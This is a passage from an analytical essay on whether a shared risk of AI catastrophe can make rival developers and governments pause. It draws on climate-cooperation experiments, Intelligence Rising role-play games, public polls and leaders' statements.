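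A resilient player who gave nothing and let the group fail could expect to keep £5. One who gave £6, an equal share of what the group needed to succeed, kept only £4. Resilient players therefore had a small financial reason to hold back, but they gave £5.18 on average, which was not significantly different statistically from the £5.54 that vulnerable players gave.

This result is more encouraging than Tan's payoffs, under which a leader deploys at once if it expects to lose 5 per cent less than its rival. But nobody in the experiment profited from another player's ruin, and even a mild sense of fairness can outweigh a sum as small as £1.

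How players became protected mattered more. When a lottery decided who was protected, 76 per cent of groups reached the target, compared with only 40 per cent when protection went to the players who did best at mental arithmetic. An AI company that believes it earned its protection through careful work may similarly feel that it owes others less. This comparison is speculative, because skill at arithmetic is very different from skill at securing a data centre.

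Malthouse and colleagues did not test groups with equal exposure, so their results cannot show whether inequality itself did harm. They describe an earlier climate game by Reindl in which groups with unequal exposure succeeded as often as groups with equal exposure, although the more exposed players contributed more.

Inequality seems to harm cooperation most when the richest people also have the least to lose. In a 2013 climate experiment that gave poorer players the greater risk, cooperation collapsed because the rich invested proportionally less in preventing the disaster. A leading AI developer with a large budget and well-protected systems is in much the same position as those rich players. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the original 90 per cent game with players who differed only in their starting sums, which ranged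 from €20 to €60, and found that poorer players still gave up a larger share of what they had.

### What carries over to an AI race

The experiments support two ideas from the formal models. A severe shared loss can make restraint worthwhile but does not guarantee it, and people hold back more readily when they can tell each other what they plan to do.

Climate games leave out the prize for winning, which is the main attraction of an AI race. A player who gives less keeps a few more euros but gains no power over the others, whereas a government that slows its AI programme may fear that a rival will dominate it permanently. The players also decide as individuals, while a company's directors answer to investors and a president answers to voters and generals.

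The danger is also simpler in the laboratory. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, a review of these experiments, points out that catastrophe in them depends on a single threshold and that players can cooperate only by giving or taking tokens. AI developers can cooperate in many ways, including sharing safety research, testing for longer and admitting inspectors. They also cannot count on having ten rounds to watch each other and adjust.

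*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* studies a race with human players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* studies one with language models. Both offer a prize for winning, but each player's losses fall only on that player. An experiment that combined a large prize with a shared disaster would be a much better test of Tan's cancellation effect.

### Simulated AI races

Role-playing games include the prize, the rivals and the shared disaster, but they are not controlled experiments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had as many as 60. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

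Two of the four teams play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. Teams compete to reach "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level of AI in the game. A dice roll usually decides whether a team's system is safe. If several teams deploy in the final turn, as often happens, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

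No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew a great deal about AI risk, and in nearly every game at least one team championed safety. Players representing companies often told governments how much safety mattered, then neglected it themselves until the last moment.

Restraint was more common earlier in the game. Some groups paused before reaching the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe. Only a few groups agreed to slow down or to develop the final system together. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity defected. This resembles the difference between Fudenberg and Koh's long race, in which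 firms can respond to each other, and Tan's final stage.

In quite a few games, the runner-up launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from deploying. Some of these attacks ruined games in which the leader had worked hard on safety. The runner-up attacked anyway because it feared not only an AI disaster but also living under its rival's values, which is high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

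The facilitators concluded that rivals need to agree in advance that each will keep its own government and values, whoever wins. Over the years, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms. Such an agreement would lower enmity, but they admit that nobody knows how to stop the winner from breaking it.

The games do not give a reliable rate of shared disasters. Facilitators filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for the rest. Before the dice were rolled, they also judged how safe each system was, so a count of disasters would partly reflect their opinions.

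Other features of the exercise may exaggerate recklessness or caution. The three facilitators helped design the game, and most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, or online. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as careful about safety, which is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would behave. Nobody risked anything real, and a team that refuses to deploy after several hours gives up the climax of the game. Still, it is striking that no team delayed at the last minute, because so many of the players had reason to take the danger seriously.

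### Belief in danger and belief in shared danger

A person can believe AI is dangerous and still expect it to harm mainly other people. Roussel and colleagues cite several surveys about AI risk, including polls by YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The table summarizes the questions.

| Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
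| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 38 to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording |
| Americans, YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| Americans, Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% said it does |
| Americans, Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% said it should |

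The first three questions are about humanity as a whole, so they assume a shared loss instead of asking about it. The researchers' question also combines extinction, which by definition would affect everyone equally, with a loss of power that could leave some people much better off than others. The fourth asks what developers should do, and people could agree with it because they fear for their job or their country.

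None of these questions is about whether the maker of a misaligned system would fare better than its rivals. A pollster could ask whether the United States would suffer more than China, less, or about the same if an American company lost control of its AI, and whether the company's executives would be safer than the public. Without such answers, it is hard to tell from high levels of concern whether people expect a common fate.

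### What developers and governments have said

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies kept building more capable systems. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and founded xAI the same year. People can evidently acknowledge a shared danger and keep racing, as they would if they expected their rivals to continue anyway.

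Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first measure alone, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind. The other two measures require rivals to take part, and no company offered to slow down unconditionally.

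Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. The signatories thus treated the lack of such tools as a separate obstacle that more alarm about AI would not remove.

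Some replies to these appeals were more about rivals and profits than about the danger. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, he had stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

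The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, had made a similar objection to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited the Chinese firm Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. The institute argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone. This objection is about what China would do, so it could persuade someone who fully accepted that a disaster would harm both countries.

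On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press. President Trump, by contrast, has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which leaves out the possibility that the winner could lose control of its own system. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

Four days before that vow, his administration had announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China described the talks simply as a dialogue on AI, and neither side agreed to slow down. The incident channel suggests some belief in shared danger, because it would be useful if one country's accident could harm the other. But it would be equally useful if officials feared that an accident would be mistaken for an attack, so it does not show that either government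 expects both countries to share the same fate.

### Whether rising concern makes a pause more likely

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see a loss of control as very costly, and that a stable pause may therefore be closer than most observers assume. Their model supports that inference. In their example with equal rivals, suppose both states come to think the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent instead of 15, and nothing else changes. A state would then join a rival's pause if it thought a disaster was at least 0.3 times as bad as winning is good, down from 1.6 times. To pause while its rival raced, it would need to think a disaster was about 3 times as bad as winning is good, down from 9.

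The evidence that concern is rising is weaker. The cited polls of Americans used different questions, so together they cannot show a trend. The expert surveys do not show rising concern either. A survey published in 2016 put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent, whereas the usual median for extinction in recent surveys is about 5 per cent. These questions differ too much to show that experts have become less worried.

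Roussel and colleagues also point to government action. In late 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. These steps show that some governments were taking AI risks more seriously. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

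Concern about AI may also rise together with the value of winning. Rendall and colleagues note that more than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A government that believed this would have more reason to fear both a loss of control and coming second. Roussel and colleagues assume in their prediction that the other variables stay the same.

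They also list domestic politics among the things their model leaves out. A president facing an election in two years may care more about being seen to win than about a disaster that might happen later. Public concern matters only if it changes what such leaders expect to gain or lose, and the American polls don't measure pressure on leaders in Beijing.

Greater concern probably makes a joint pause easier to arrange, but it is unlikely to produce one unless each side also expects the other to stop. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 do not settle whether this is true, because the company was repairing its own systems. It would be more informative to ask officials in Washington and Beijing the same questions every year, including whether they think the other government would keep to a pause.
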